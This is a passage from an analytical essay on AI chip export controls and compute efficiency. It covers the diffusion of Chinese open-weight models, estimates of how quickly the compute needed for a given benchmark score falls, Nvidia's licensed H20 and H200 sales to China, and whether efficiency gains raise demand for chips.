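American companies use these weights too. Perplexity, a search company, released a modified version of R1 within a month of the original. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a code editor, acknowledged building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said about three quarters of the final model's compute went into its own additional training. Cursor is the clearest case of what the diffusion claim predicts, since a company with access to American chips took a model from a lab short of them and added more compute.

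However, it is hard to credit the chip shortage with the spread of these models. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 without facing a significant shortage, and a Chinese lab might publish its weights to win users abroad even if it had plenty of chips. The shortage may have made these models cheaper to run and more attractive, but publishing their weights did far more to spread them than any single efficient method did.

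Methods and weights also stay public after the shortage ends. *The Closing Window*, which asks whether governments could still restrain AI development later, rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If a government lifted a chip ban and later reimposed it, engineers would still know how to use techniques such as latent attention.

### How fast followers catch up

Aaron Scher of MIRI tried to measure the access effect directly. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. The median was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was almost 60-fold. At those rates, the compute needed for a given score halves every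 two to three months.

The table shows how long a developer with constant compute would have to wait to match a model that someone has just released.

| Developer's compute, relative to that model's | At 6× a year | At 16× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| One hundredth | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| One thousandth | 46 months | 30 months | 20 months |

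The longer waits are less certain, because methods that work at large scale may save much less at a thousandth of the compute.

One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Developers widely believe that both used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, later models that match it with less will look like a breakthrough even if methods have hardly changed. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, with a similar score and apparently far less compute, but methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in a week.

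Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim that the models were the main cause. But the critic's broader doubt about the method still seems right to me, because the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which is far too wide for any average to mean much.

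The true rate may be lower for two other reasons. Developers have become better at tuning models for well-known benchmarks, and newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven months apart. The newer one beat the older with a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

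Scher forecast a 20-fold efficiency gain over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2-fold and 200-fold. Specifically, he predicted that by late September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of what DeepSeek had used. The critic's forecast was close to his, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold saving. DeepSeek's own V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, which is far more than either forecast and two thirds as much as V3.2-Exp. This is weak evidence about Scher's forecast, because DeepSeek trained a small model on a lot of text to make it cheap to run, and another lab may have needed much less compute.

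Scher's figures are higher than the sixfold rate partly because they include savings from distillation and the other advantages of following a leader. Those savings belong in an estimate of how fast capabilities spread, but they do not measure how inventive followers are, and they would shrink if leaders protected their models better.

### The reopening of chip sales to China

We could test the diffusion claim if a large supply of chips suddenly reached labs that had been short of them. Since 2025 the US government has twice allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China, first of the H20 and then of the much stronger H200, but few chips arrived either time.

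Nvidia could sell the H20 without a license until April 9, 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 27, almost all of it from before the license requirement. In the following quarter it sold none to China, according to Fortune (2025). In August the US government agreed to grant licenses, and Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in a quarter if political problems were resolved.

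Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities had spent the previous weeks discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, a Chinese regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In the end, Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 licenses.

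The H200 followed a similar course. The US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Beijing let in small numbers of H200s for training, but wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. Each company's US license covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

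| Period | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 27, 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| Quarter to July 27, 2025 | H20 | none |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | about $0.06 billion |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | H200 | under $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion |
| From November 2026 | H200 | none planned |

The figure for the quarter to July 2026 comes from TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), which puts the H200's share at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue. The last two rows come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She didn't explain why or say whether they would resume.

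A second Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. At the earlier price of roughly $38,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter would cover about 63,000 chips, which is consistent with about six companies getting 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips would be worth about $23 billion, nearly ten times those licensed sales. Either Nvidia recorded most of its sales of these chips elsewhere, or the 600,000 estimate, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

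### Why the reopenings don't test recovery

The national effect was too small to detect. If Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s, then 63,000 H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, add 2%. Even the whole Hong Kong stockpile would add 18%. That increase would shorten the lag between Chinese and American models by less than a month, according to the formula used earlier.

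For a single lab, 10,000 chips matter much more. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, a lab could use them to repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro in about a month. It is hard to compare the companies that received H200s with those that didn't, because Reuters doesn't name the recipients and Beijing presumably chose them for reasons that also affect how well they do. Those that received chips in the autumn probably haven't released models trained on them yet.

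The supply of other chips was changing at the same time. Kok and colleagues cite a projection, made before the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers, that Chinese companies' rented compute would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2.8 million during 2027. That would have added almost 30 times as much compute as the H200 sales did. A Chinese lab that got licensed H200s in October may soon lose more rented chips than it gained in H200s.

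The H20 is also a poor test, because it suits inference better than training. Even a full reopening of sales would mostly have helped labs serve their users. Labs also had no reason to trust either reopening to last, and a company that expects to lose access to chips again will keep looking for ways to use fewer of them.

A good test would need a large and lasting increase in supply, preferably one that reached only some labs, and labs that disclose how much compute they use. We could then see whether methods developed during the shortage worked as well on more hardware, and whether the labs kept improving them. British inventors soon returned to their usual mix of machines when they could buy American cotton again after the Civil War. Nobody knows whether AI labs would also lose interest in efficiency, though American labs have far more chips and have not lost interest.

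### Whether efficiency increases the demand for chips

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many more uses. Such a rise in total consumption is an extreme form of the rebound effect. If the same happens with AI, efficient methods will never end a chip shortage, because they also increase demand for chips.

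Whether it holds depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let ε be the percentage by which people increase their use of AI when its price falls by 1%. If methods become A times as efficient and prices fall to match, people use A^ε times as much AI, and each unit takes 1/A as many chips. The number of chips they need therefore changes by a factor of

A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

With a fourfold efficiency gain, chip demand halves if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and doubles if ε is 1.5. The Jevons effect requires ε to be above 1.

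When R1 became famous in January 2025, investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. That fear has so far been wrong. Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up from $41.1 billion a year earlier. During that quarter, it raised its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion.

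If efficiency rose sixfold over that year and caused the whole 2.2-fold increase in revenue, ε would be about 1.4. But that is an upper limit, since companies also bought chips because models could do new things, rivals were buying them, and investors provided the money. Nvidia is one of those investors, with $99 billion in equity stakes in its customers and other companies. If revenue would have doubled without any gain in efficiency, ε would be only about 1.05, and if it would have grown 2.5-fold, ε would be below 1. The figures rule out a collapse in demand, but they don't show whether efficiency raised it.

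Shortages also hide the effect, because when factories can't make more chips, extra demand raises prices and waiting times instead of the number of chips in use. Nvidia says it faces supply constraints, and TNW quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying sales would be much higher without them. Nvidia has told customers that servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027.

The same pattern is more extreme in China. DeepSeek's methods made long texts much cheaper to process, yet the unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to AsiaOne. Efficient methods did not satisfy Chinese demand for chips and may have increased it, though prices would probably have risen anyway because so few H200s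 were for sale.

A more informative test would be a price cut on an unchanged model. If the price halves and customers soon use more than twice as many tokens, ε is above 1 for that model, provided the increase did not come from customers switching from a competitor.

If ε is above 1, published methods could even hurt labs that are short of chips. A method that lets every chip do four times as much useful work makes each chip worth more to companies that can buy freely, so they bid more for the available supply. A small lab would gain from the method but might pay more for its next server.
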